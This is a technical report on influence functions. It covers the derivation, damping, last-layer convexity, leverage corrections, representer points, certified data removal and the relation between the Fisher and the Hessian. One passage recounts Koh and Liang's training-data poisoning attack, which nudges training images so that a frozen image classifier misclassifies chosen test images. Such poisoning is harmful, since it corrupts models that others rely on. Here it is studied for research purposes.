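# Last-layer influence functions, the Fisher information matrix as a substitute for the Hessian, and the diagonal approximation

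## Influence functions and the three shortcuts

An influence function is a first-order estimate of how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Researchers use it to estimate, without retraining, what the model's parameters or its prediction on a test case would have been if that example had been left out. The method comes from robust statistics. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) traces it to work by Jaeckel and Hampel in the early 1970s, with precursors in the 1940s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced it to deep learning.

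One of Koh and Liang's case studies shows how influence functions can help explain a model's errors. They removed 20 of the 24 young children from a dataset of diabetic patients, so that three of the four who remained had returned to hospital. They then trained a model on about 20,000 patients to predict who would return, and it made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did little to reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang computed how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one of these test children, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

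The estimate requires the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which has one row and one column for every parameter. Computing that inverse is infeasible for a large network, so practitioners use an approximation that requires less computation. They often combine some of three shortcuts: using only the parameters of the network's final layer, replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, and keeping only the diagonal of whichever matrix they have.

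### Loss, gradient and Hessian

Suppose a model has p adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ, and n training examples z₁, …, zₙ. A loss function L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on example z. The training loss is the average

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ),

and training is a search for a θ that makes R small. (A penalty on large parameters, if there is one, counts as part of L.) The gradient ∇R(θ) is the vector of first derivatives, the slope of the loss in each parameter. The Hessian ∇²R(θ) is a p × p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in parameter i changes as parameter j moves. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along p mutually perpendicular directions. A zero eigenvalue means a flat direction, and a negative one means a direction in which the loss bends downwards.

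A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and strictly convex if that line runs above the graph everywhere except at its ends. A strictly convex loss has at most one minimiser, but influence functions also need the Hessian to have an inverse there, which strict convexity doesn't guarantee. For example, θ⁴ is strictly convex, but its second derivative is zero at the minimum, so a formula that divides by it fails there. A strongly convex loss has curvature above some fixed positive number in every direction, so its Hessian always has an inverse. Adding a penalty (c/2)‖θ‖², with c positive, to any convex loss raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by c and makes the loss strongly convex. Koh and Liang say they assume strict convexity but use a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence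 Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explicitly assume strong convexity.

### Deriving the score

Let θ̂ be the minimiser of R, and let z be the training example whose removal is in question. The derivation, here in the form that Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, use, removes z gradually. Define

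θ(ε) = the minimiser of R(θ) − (ε/n) L(z, θ).

At ε = 0 this is θ̂, and at ε = 1 the example is gone. (The remaining sum still carries the factor 1/n where 1/(n − 1) would be its true average, but a constant factor does not move a minimiser.) The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

∇R(θ(ε)) − (ε/n) ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This is the stationarity condition. Because it holds all along the path, its derivative with respect to ε is zero as well:

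[∇²R(θ(ε)) − (ε/n) ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] dθ/dε − (1/n) ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Now set ε = 0. The second term in the bracket disappears and the first becomes H = ∇²R(θ̂), the Hessian at the trained parameters. Writing g_train for ∇L(z, θ̂), this leaves H dθ/dε = (1/n) g_train, and multiplying by the inverse gives

dθ/dε = (1/n) H⁻¹ g_train.

That is the exact rate of change at the start of the path. The approximation comes in the next step, which assumes that the rate stays the same all the way to ε = 1:

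θ(1) − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ g_train.

To get from parameters to a prediction, take a test example with loss gradient g_test at θ̂ and apply the chain rule. The test loss changes by approximately (1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train. The factor 1/n is the same for every training example, so the influence score usually omits it:

score = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train.

Throughout this report, a positive score means that removing the example raises the test loss, so the example was helpful. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sign convention. Koh and Liang define influence by adding weight to an example, as do Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, so for them a positive influence on the test loss marks a harmful example. The two definitions differ only in sign because, to first order, adding and removing an example have equal and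 opposite effects.

A toy case shows the size of the approximation error. Let the model be a single number θ and the loss on a data point y be ½(θ − y)², so that the minimiser is the mean and H = 1. Take ten data points with mean 5, one of which is 14. The formula predicts that removing the 14 would change the mean to 5 + (5 − 14)/10 = 4.1, but the true mean is 36/9 = 4. The formula underestimates the change because H still includes the removed point's curvature. A Newton step, which uses the same formula with the Hessian of the remaining data, gives exactly 4.

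The gap in accuracy between the Newton step and the influence function widens as the number of parameters grows. Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse logistic regression with d random Gaussian features, where d is well below √n. When one random example is removed, the Newton step's error relative to the retrained parameters is of order d/n², and the influence function's is of order d^(3/2)/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. For a convex loss, their guarantee for the Newton step requires strong convexity only in a neighbourhood of that step, whereas earlier proofs required it everywhere. The influence function is still useful because it needs less computation. It reuses one H⁻¹ for all removals, while the Newton step needs a new inverse for each.

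Koh and Liang compared gradients without H⁻¹ on a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, and every image with the other label appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative. Many same-label images were in fact harmful. The inverse Hessian enlarges the effect of a gradient that points along a direction of low curvature, where changing the parameters raises the loss on the other training examples only slightly. Approximating H can therefore change which examples look influential, and even whether they look helpful or harmful.

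### What damping does

The derivation makes two assumptions that often fail for neural networks. Setting ε = 0 in the stationarity condition requires that ∇R(θ̂) = 0, meaning that training reached a minimum, and solving for dθ/dε requires that H has an inverse. A network with more parameters than training examples typically has many equally good minima joined by flat directions, so H has zero eigenvalues and no inverse. Engineers also tend to stop training early, when the gradient is not zero and some eigenvalues of H may be negative. Retraining without z then changes the parameters both because z is absent and because training continues. Bae and colleagues point out that the effect of the additional training is only a nuisance to someone who wants to know the effect of z.

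The standard remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to every diagonal entry of H before inverting it. This raises each eigenvalue by λ. With λ = 0.01, the inverse barely changes along a direction with curvature 1, but along a direction with curvature 0.0001 it multiplies the gradient by 99 instead of 10,000. If H has negative eigenvalues, λ must exceed the magnitude of the most negative one to make all the curvatures positive. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a small convolutional network that had not converged, and *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same value because negative eigenvalues would stop its solver from converging.

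Bae and colleagues show that damping also changes the retraining problem that the formula approximates to first order. The new problem adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖², for moving away from the trained parameters. This penalty has zero gradient at θ̂ and adds exactly λI to the Hessian, so the same derivation applies. To handle unfinished training too, they replace the training loss with a term that penalises departures from the trained network's own predictions, which makes the trained parameters optimal by construction. They call the solution of this modified problem the proximal Bregman response function. Several later studies compare influence estimates with it instead of with actual retraining, but agreement with it is a weaker claim than agreement with a model trained without the example.

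### The cost of the inverse

Forming H takes on the order of np² operations, inverting it takes on the order of p³, and storing it requires space for p² numbers. An ordinary computer can manage this for a small model. Koh and Liang's ten-class digit classifier has p = 7,840 parameters and n = 55,000 training images, so H has about 61 million entries and takes roughly 3 × 10¹² operations to form and 5 × 10¹¹ to invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) worked with language models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. A Hessian over all 52 billion would have 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and inverting it at 10¹⁸ operations per second would take more than four million years.

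The score requires only the vector H⁻¹ g_test, not H⁻¹ itself. One can compute this vector once per test example and then multiply it with each training gradient. Two iterative methods find the vector without forming H or H⁻¹. Conjugate gradients minimises the quadratic ½vᵀHv − g_testᵀv over v, and each step needs one product of H with a vector, computed over the whole training set. LiSSA, which *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016) introduced for convex optimisation, adds up the series g_test + (I − H)g_test + (I − H)²g_test + …, after scaling the loss so that the series converges. It estimates each product from a small random sample of training examples.

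LiSSA converges to the right answer in principle, but it can need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and stopping early introduces a bias. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, a thousand terms of the series add up to a factor of about 950, while the exact inverse gives 10,000. Wang and colleagues describe this as implicit damping, and they found that the low-curvature directions it suppresses matter a good deal for the quality of the estimates. LiSSA can therefore approximate the exact inverse poorly, which is a problem for any experiment that uses it as the reference.

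### Three separate choices

Each of the three shortcuts changes a different part of g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train.

Restricting the calculation to the final linear layer reduces p, the number of parameters. The gradients g_test and g_train and the matrix H then contain only that layer's entries, and H may become small enough to invert exactly. The estimate is then for a model whose earlier layers stay fixed when the training example is removed.

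Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix does not reduce p, the number of parameters, so the matrix is just as large and takes as much computation to invert. The Fisher matrix is an average of products of first derivatives, so computing it requires no second derivatives of the network. It also has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

The diagonal approximation is the most drastic of the three shortcuts. A diagonal matrix has p entries where a full one has p², and inverting it takes only p divisions. One milder version, the block-diagonal approximation, keeps the curvature within each layer and drops the curvature between layers.

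Any of these shortcuts can be combined with any other. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* takes gradients for the last layer only but keeps a damped Hessian. *HesScale* (2022) drops the off-diagonal entries without using the Fisher. It estimates the diagonal of the Hessian itself, with computation that grows linearly with the size of the network. Grosse and colleagues use many layers, a substitute for the Hessian and a compressed form of each layer's block. When a method that combines several shortcuts performs poorly, the result does not show which one caused the problem. Hong and colleagues therefore split their chain of curvature approximations into steps and measure the error of each.

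### Measuring accuracy

The direct test of influence estimates is leave-one-out retraining. For a given test example, the experimenter picks some training examples, retrains the model without each of them in turn, and records how much the test loss changes. The leave-one-out correlation compares these changes with the ones the influence function predicts. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their rank order. Under strong convexity, retraining from scratch and retraining from θ̂ lead to the same result because there is only one minimum, but for a neural network the results can differ. The effect of removing one example among tens of thousands is also small, and random variation from initialisation and data order can easily exceed it.

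Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a test with a larger signal, the linear datamodelling score (LDS). It works as follows.

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it, and train a model on each subset.
2. Record each model's output on a test example.
3. For each subset, predict that output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
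4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the m outputs and the m predictions, and average it over many test examples.

With the sign convention above, a larger sum predicts a lower test loss, so the output in step 2 should be the negative of the loss. The benchmark library *dattri* (2024) uses 50 models, each trained on half of the data. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets and trains several models on each, with different random seeds.

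LDS values from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, because noise in retraining pulls the score towards zero by different amounts. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, derive the size of this effect for the Pearson version of the score. If r is the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and the experimenter averages over s seeds, the measured correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + r/s). They estimate a median r of 3.43 for a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task. With five seeds per subset, perfect predictions would score about 0.77 on the first and 0.98 on the second. With one seed, they would score below 0.5 on the first.

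Neither measure tests whether the predicted changes have the right size. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that rank correlation stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions, and Pearson correlation stays the same when they are multiplied by a positive constant. An approximate curvature matrix that is ten times too large in every direction would make every score ten times too small without changing either correlation. Only errors that differ between directions can lower the correlations.

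## Why the final layer gives a tractable, convex problem

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind the influence formula. But if the parameters of the lower layers stay fixed, the final layer is a linear model on fixed inputs, and its training loss is convex. In some image classifiers, the final layer is also small enough that its Hessian can be inverted exactly.

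### The gradient and the Hessian

The layers below the last one turn each input into a vector f of d features. Last-layer influence freezes these features, treating them as unchanged when a training example is removed. The final layer has a weight matrix W with one row wₖ for each of K classes, so it has Kd parameters. It computes a score, or logit, sₖ = wₖ·f for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into a vector p of probabilities pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. This model is softmax regression, or logistic regression when there are two classes.

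Let y be the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Differentiating the loss with respect to a logit gives pₖ − yₖ, and differentiating that logit with respect to the weight Wₖⱼ gives fⱼ. The derivative of the loss with respect to Wₖⱼ is therefore (pₖ − yₖ)fⱼ. The Kronecker product u ⊗ v of two vectors lists u₁v, then u₂v, and so on, so the whole gradient is

g = (p − y) ⊗ f.

It has Kd entries, but K + d numbers are enough to store it.

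For the Hessian, differentiate again. The derivative of pₖ with respect to sₗ is pₖ(1 − pₖ) when k = l and −pₖpₗ otherwise, which is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. The features do not depend on W, so no other terms appear, and averaging over the n training examples gives

H = (1/n) Σᵢ (diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ) ⊗ fᵢfᵢᵀ.

The Hessian does not depend on the labels, which is why the Fisher information matrix equals the Hessian at this layer. For linear regression with half the squared error as the loss, the prediction error replaces p − y in the gradient, and the identity matrix replaces diag(p) − ppᵀ in the Hessian.

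To prove that H has no negative eigenvalues, take any direction in weight space, written as a K × d matrix V. Moving W along V changes the logits of example i at the rates u = Vfᵢ. The curvature that this example contributes along V is

uᵀ(diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ)u = Σₖ pᵢₖuₖ² − (Σₖ pᵢₖuₖ)².

The right-hand side is the variance of a quantity that takes the value uₖ with probability pᵢₖ. A variance is never negative, so H is positive semidefinite. This holds for every W, so the loss is convex everywhere.

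### Where strict convexity fails

The proof above shows that cross-entropy is convex in the weights of a linear layer, but it does not establish the strict convexity that is commonly claimed. The variance is zero whenever all the entries of u are equal, so the loss is flat along any V that shifts all K logits of each training example by the same amount. Zhu and Cangelosi assume strict convexity for influence functions in general and infer that the Hessian is positive definite. *Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation*, a tutorial, makes the same assumption and writes out the inverse for logistic regression without any penalty.

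Softmax regression always has such flat directions. Adding the same vector a to every class's weights changes every logit by a·f, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since a can be any vector of d numbers, there are at least d independent flat directions. Koh and Liang's digit classifier, with ten classes and 784 pixels, would have at least 784 if they had trained it without a penalty. Logistic regression with a single weight vector avoids this redundancy, as does fixing one class's weights at zero.

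Other flat directions come from the features. If some non-zero vector a satisfies a·fᵢ = 0 for every training example, adding a to one class's weights changes no training prediction. This happens when a feature is zero throughout the training set or duplicates another feature, and it must happen when there are more features than examples. With 2,048 features and 1,800 images, at least 248 linearly independent vectors have this property. Unlike the redundancy between classes, moving along these directions can change the prediction for a test image, because its features may have a component along a. The model can therefore reach different, equally good minima depending on how training proceeds, as the lecture notes *A Toy Model* (2021) observe for least squares.

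A minimum may also fail to exist. Suppose one training example has feature 1 and a positive label, and another has feature −1 and a negative label. The logistic loss on each is log(1 + e^(−w)), which is strictly convex but keeps decreasing as w grows. The same happens whenever some W classifies every training example correctly, because scaling up that W drives the loss towards zero without reaching it. The stationarity condition then has no solution, and the optimiser returns whatever weights it had when it stopped.

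### What an L2 penalty restores

An L2 penalty (c/2)‖W‖², with c positive, fixes all of these problems. It adds c to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which makes the loss strongly convex and gives it exactly one minimum. Among weight matrices that differ only by a vector added to every class, the penalty is smallest for the one whose class vectors sum to zero. Damping the Hessian also makes it invertible, but it does not change the training loss, so it does not give the original problem a unique minimum.

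The size of c also matters. Without a penalty, the curvature of the logistic loss shrinks toward zero as the logits grow. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and about 0.000045 at a logit of 10, so no positive lower bound holds for all weights. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that earlier accuracy proofs required strong convexity everywhere, a condition that often fails even in convex problems. In the standard form of those proofs, the error bound grows with the inverse cube of the smallest curvature. A tiny penalty therefore meets the theorem's requirement but may give a bound too loose to be useful.

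People usually choose c for predictive accuracy. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026), for example, fits L2-regularised logistic regressions to standardised frozen features and selects the penalty strength by cross-validation on the training set. Removing a training image could change both the standardisation and the chosen penalty, but the influence formula holds both fixed.

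### Leverage

The influence function can be far off even when the loss is quadratic. Take least squares with one weight w, features (1, 1, 2) and targets (1, 2, 2). The sum of squared features is 6 and the sum of features times targets is 7, so w = 7/6. Without the third point, the sums are 2 and 3, so w = 1.5. Removing the point therefore increases w by 0.333. The influence function predicts an increase of only 0.111, because it divides the third point's gradient, (7/3 − 2) × 2 = 2/3, by the original sum of squares, 6.

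The estimate is too small because, as with the mean earlier, the formula keeps the removed point's curvature, and here that is most of the total. The point's share of the total is its leverage, h = 2²/6 = 2/3. With several features, write M = Σᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ and h = fᵀM⁻¹f. A standard identity for the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change gives

(M − ffᵀ)⁻¹f = M⁻¹f / (1 − h).

The actual change in the weights is therefore exactly the influence estimate multiplied by 1/(1 − h). Here h = 2/3, so the factor is 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 and the actual change is 3 × 0.111 = 0.333.

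| Point removed | Leverage | Influence estimate | Actual change in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/6 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| (1, 2) | 1/6 | −0.139 | −0.167 |
| (2, 2) | 2/3 | 0.111 | 0.333 |

The influence function ranks the second point as the most influential when it is really the third. So leverage can distort the ranking as well as the size of the estimates. If all the leverages were equal, the ranking would be correct and every estimate would be too small by the same factor.

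In least squares without a penalty, the leverages sum to the number of independent features, so their average is d/n for d independent features and n examples. The error is negligible with 50 features and 50,000 examples. If the examples' feature vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples, every leverage is 1 and the correction is infinite, because removing any example leaves the loss flat in a new direction.

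Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the same correction to logistic regression, with p(1 − p)fᵀH⁻¹f/n as the leverage. The result is the Newton step rather than the exact answer, because the curvature changes as the weights move. For a group of examples, they add up the corrected individual effects. They tested this on five binary classification tasks, four of them with frozen features from pre-trained networks, by removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training set and refitting. The ordinary influence function usually underestimated the changes, while the rescaled version mostly matched them. On a cat-versus-dog task, the ordinary estimates also ranked the removed groups in the wrong order.

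On a dataset of dogs and fish with 2,048 features and 1,800 images, the ordinary influence function became accurate only when the penalty was strong. A strong penalty supplies most of the curvature, so removing one image hardly changes it. The penalty needed for accurate influence estimates may be stronger than the one that gives the best classifier.

### What freezing the lower layers omits

Last-layer influence estimates the effect of removing a training example and retraining only the final layer, often called the head, on the same features. This is the full effect of removing the example when the lower layers were trained on another dataset and then kept fixed. If the whole network was trained on the example, removing it would also change the features, and the last-layer score omits that change.

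The Schur complement, a standard tool for inverting a matrix in blocks, shows exactly what is missing. Split the Hessian of the whole network into a block A for the lower layers, a block C for the final layer, and a block B for the curvature between them:

H = [A B; Bᵀ C].

Split each gradient in the same way into a lower part a and a final-layer part b. If the inverses exist, the full influence score is

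b_testᵀ C⁻¹ b_train + (a_test − BC⁻¹b_test)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a_train − BC⁻¹b_train), where S = A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ.

The first term is the last-layer score. The second is the influence that acts through changes in the features, and freezing the lower layers drops it. Each bracket in the second term is the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the lower-layer parameters, accounting for how the head adjusts when the features change. The Schur complement S is the curvature of the training loss in those parameters when the head adjusts in the same way.

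The dropped term can change the sign of the score, as in this example of a network with one lower parameter and one final parameter. Let A = 2, B = 1 and C = 1, so that S = 1, and let the gradients be (3, 1) for the training example and (−1, 1) for the test example. The last-layer score is 1, which marks the training example as helpful. The dropped term is (−1 − 1)(3 − 1) = −4, so the full score is −3 and the training example is harmful.

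Even if B were zero, a_testᵀA⁻¹a_train would remain in the dropped term. Freezing the lower layers is therefore a stronger assumption than the block-diagonal approximation, which keeps each layer's own contribution. When the training and test examples are the same and H is positive definite, the dropped term cannot be negative, so freezing never overestimates an example's influence on its own loss. For two different examples, freezing can overestimate or underestimate the influence, and only experiments that compare layers can show how large the error is in a real network.

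Another way to obtain a convex problem is to approximate the whole network with a linear model instead of freezing its lower layers. TRAK, the attribution method that introduced the LDS, does this with a logistic regression that uses gradients as features. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also starts from logistic regression, for which a closed-form estimate of the effect of removing an example has existed since 1981. With this approach, the estimate still includes influence through the lower layers, but its accuracy depends on how well the linear model approximates the network.

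### How small the layer is

*Laplace Redux* (2021), a paper on estimating a network's uncertainty from the curvature of its loss, describes the last-layer matrix as small relative to the entire network. The matrix can still be large in absolute terms, because the number of Hessian entries is the square of the number of weights.

| Final layer | Weights | Hessian entries | Storage at 4 bytes per entry |
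|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 features, two classes (one weight vector) | 2,048 | 4.2 million | 17 megabytes |
| 2,048 features, 1,000 classes | 2.0 million | 4.2 × 10¹² | 17 terabytes |
| 4,096 features, 128,000 tokens | 524 million | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 exabytes |

A laptop can easily invert the Hessian in the first row. The last row has the dimensions of the output layer in a language model of roughly eight billion parameters, where each token in the vocabulary is a class. Its Hessian is far too large to store or invert, so the calculation still needs another approximation even when it is restricted to this layer.

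The Hessian's Kronecker form allows an approximation that is easier to invert. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) writes each example's Hessian for the classification layer of ResNet-50, an image network, as a Kronecker product. The average of these products is generally not a Kronecker product, but replacing it with the Kronecker product of the averaged factors leaves only a K × K matrix and a d × d matrix to invert. For the language model above, the K × K matrix alone would still take up about 66 gigabytes.

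Some language models, including GPT-2, use the same weights to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so the features depend on the final layer's weights. The problem is then convex only if one treats the input and output weights as separate parameters and freezes the input weights.

### Koh and Liang's frozen Inception model

The dog and fish images come from Koh and Liang, who took 900 of each from ImageNet. They trained only the top layer of Inception v3, a pre-trained image network, which is equivalent to training a logistic regression on the features from the frozen layers. They compared this model with a support vector machine that measures similarity between raw pixels. Both models correctly classified a test image of a fish. For the support vector machine, the most influential training images were close to the test image in pixel space, and nearby fish mostly helped the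 prediction while nearby dogs mostly harmed it. For the Inception model, influence depended much less on pixel distance, and some of the most helpful images were dogs.

They then used influence to attack the training data. The formula gave them the direction to change a training image's pixels to raise the loss on a chosen test image. They took a small step in that direction, retrained the top layer, and repeated this up to 100 times, keeping the change too small to be visible. The original model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 335 of them (57%), altering one training image was enough to flip the prediction. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

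Koh and Liang retrained the top layer at every step, so these flips are real effects and not just predictions of the formula. The flips reflect changes to the head only, since the rest of the network was never trained on the altered images. Koh and Liang attribute the attack's success to moving a training example in a direction where the data vary little, which makes the model overfit there. They expect the attack to be harder with more training examples. Their dataset had fewer images than features, a condition in which a single example can have the most leverage.

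### Representer points

With an L2 penalty on the final layer, one can trace a prediction back to the training examples without inverting any matrix. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from the training loss plus λ‖W‖². Where its gradient in W is zero,

(1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)fᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0.

Solving for W gives W = Σᵢ αᵢfᵢᵀ, with αᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ)/(2λn). The logits of a test example are therefore

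W f_test = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ·f_test).

Each term is the representer value of one training example. This value is large when the training example's features resemble the test example's and the model fits the training example's label poorly. The theorem requires a positive λ and a stationary point, but not a global minimum, so it also applies to a network whose lower layers were trained on the same data.

The result describes exactly how the current weights produce a logit, but not how the logit would change if an example were removed. Suppose the training set consists of two identical points with feature 1 and target 1, the loss is half the squared error, and λ = 0.05. The prediction is 0.909, and each point has a representer value of 0.455. Removing one point does not change the prediction, because the average loss is the same with one point as with two. The influence function correctly gives zero,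 provided that the penalty counts as part of each example's loss. Up to sign, the representer value equals what the influence formula would give for a logit if the Hessian contained only the penalty's curvature, 2λI, and the training gradient contained only the data term.

For a network trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues retrain the final layer with it, using the original network's outputs as targets. On a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the reconstructed outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. The retraining took about 7 seconds. Computing the representer values for one test image then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. For more than 30% of the test images, the influence of every training image was exactly zero. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the gradient of the loss, which nearly vanishes where the loss is almost flat. Measuring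 influence on a logit instead of the loss would avoid this.

In one example, the model misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most suppressed the antelope logit. Each of the four contained an antelope but was labeled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant.

In another test, they flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset of cars and horses. Checking the examples with the largest |α| for their given label uncovered as many flipped labels as checking by influence, and the corrected data gave a more accurate model. This |α| is proportional to one minus the probability of the given label, so ranking by it is the same as ranking by the penalised model's training loss. In a spam dataset with 10% of labels flipped, Koh and Liang found that ranking by influence did better than ranking by training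 loss. The evidence on which ranking is better at finding wrong labels is therefore mixed. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists one drawback of representer points as their dependence on only the final layer's features, whereas influence functions can use the entire model.

### Certified data removal

When someone asks a company to delete their data, the company may also have to remove the data's effect on a trained model. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for doing this in linear models with a provable guarantee. Training is random in this setting, so removal should produce nearly the same distribution of models as retraining without the data. In ε-certified removal, the probability of any set of models differs between the two procedures by a factor of at most e^ε. A weaker version allows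 an additional difference δ.

Even if the new weights are close to the retrained ones, they can reveal that a removed example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear regression in which each training example has a feature that no other example has. Retraining with an L2 penalty sets the weight on the removed example's feature to zero. If an approximate method leaves a tiny non-zero weight there, that weight shows the example was in the data.

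The removal method takes a Newton step, which for least squares gives exactly the weights that retraining would. For logistic regression, the loss on the remaining data still has a small gradient after the step. If the features have length at most 1 and the penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖² per example, the size of that gradient is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), so making λ ten times smaller makes the bound a hundred times larger. The method hides this gradient by adding a random linear term to the loss during training. A model with a small gradient is then an exact minimum for a slightly different random term, so someone who sees only the weights cannot reliably tell whether the model was retrained or updated with the Newton step.

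Errors accumulate over successive removals, so the method keeps a running total of the bounds and retrains the model once the total exceeds a budget. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the actual data. In their digit experiment, it was several orders of magnitude tighter than the worst-case bound but still far above the true error. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) relaxes the definition for large d, so that the guarantee only has to hold on a set of datasets with probability at least 1 − φ.

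The method supported more than 10,000 removals before retraining in a test on a million scene images, with features from a publicly available network. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining the linear model.

By itself, the guarantee covers only the head. It extends to the whole model if the feature network was not trained on the removed data. Otherwise, Guo and colleagues require a differentially private feature network, which means its training limits how much any single example can affect the result. The privacy parameters ε and δ of the two parts then add up. On photographs of house numbers, at a total ε of about 0.1, a private feature network with a removable head reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a fully private network.

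## When the Fisher information matrix equals the Hessian

The logits are linear in the final layer's weights but non-linear in the weights of the layers below. This non-linearity adds a term to the Hessian that also depends on the training labels. The Fisher information matrix omits that term, which can be large when the Hessian covers the whole network.

### Splitting the Hessian in two

For one training example, let s be the vector of the network's outputs (in a classifier, the logits), and treat the loss as a function of s and the label y. Write J for the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, with one row per output. Write e for the gradient of the loss with respect to s, and Λ for its matrix of second derivatives with respect to s. By the chain rule, the gradient in the parameters is Jᵀe. Differentiating this product gives one term from the change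 in e and another from the change in J. Averaged over the training set, the Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀΛᵢJᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ eᵢₖ ∇²sᵢₖ.

The first sum is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), G, and the second is the residual term, Q. Replacing each output with its linear approximation at the current parameters makes every ∇²sᵢₖ zero, so Q vanishes and G is the Hessian of the loss for the linearised model.

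A small network shows how different G and H can be. Let the output be s = w₂ max(w₁x, 0), with x = 1, w₁ = w₂ = 1, a target of 0 and half the squared error as the loss. Then J = (1, 1), e = 1 and Λ = 1. The only non-zero second derivative of s is the one that mixes w₁ and w₂, so

G = [1 1; 1 1], Q = [0 1; 1 0], H = [1 2; 2 1].

H has eigenvalues 3 and −1, while G has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The GGN omits the negative curvature and some of the positive curvature.

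The split between network and loss depends on what counts as an output. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, follows earlier advice to treat the softmax as part of the loss, so that the outputs are logits rather than probabilities. The GGN then linearises less of the calculation and also equals the Fisher.

### Why the Fisher equals the GGN

Suppose the loss is −log p(y|s), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. The Fisher is

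F = (1/n) Σᵢ E[∇log p(y|xᵢ) ∇log p(y|xᵢ)ᵀ],

where xᵢ is a training input and the expectation is over labels y drawn from the model's own prediction for xᵢ. The training labels do not appear. Each gradient here is −Jᵢᵀe, and Jᵢ does not depend on y, so

F = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ E[eeᵀ] Jᵢ.

The Fisher therefore equals the GGN whenever E[eeᵀ] = Λ for every example. This holds for any exponential family in its natural parameters, meaning any distribution of the form

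log p(y|s) = s·T(y) − A(s) + log h(y).

T(y) is a fixed summary of the label, and A(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes two steps.

1. Differentiating the loss twice in s gives Λ = ∇²A(s), which does not contain y.
2. The probabilities sum to one for every s. Differentiating that sum once gives E[e] = 0, and differentiating again gives E[eeᵀ] = E[Λ]. By step 1, Λ is the same for every label, so E[Λ] = Λ.

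For softmax cross-entropy, e = p − y and Λ = diag(p) − ppᵀ, as shown in the previous section. Λ is the covariance matrix of y when the class is drawn from p, so it equals E[eeᵀ]. Half the squared error is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with mean s and variance 1. For this loss e = s − y, so when y is drawn from that Gaussian, E[e²] = 1, which is also the second derivative of the loss with respect to s.

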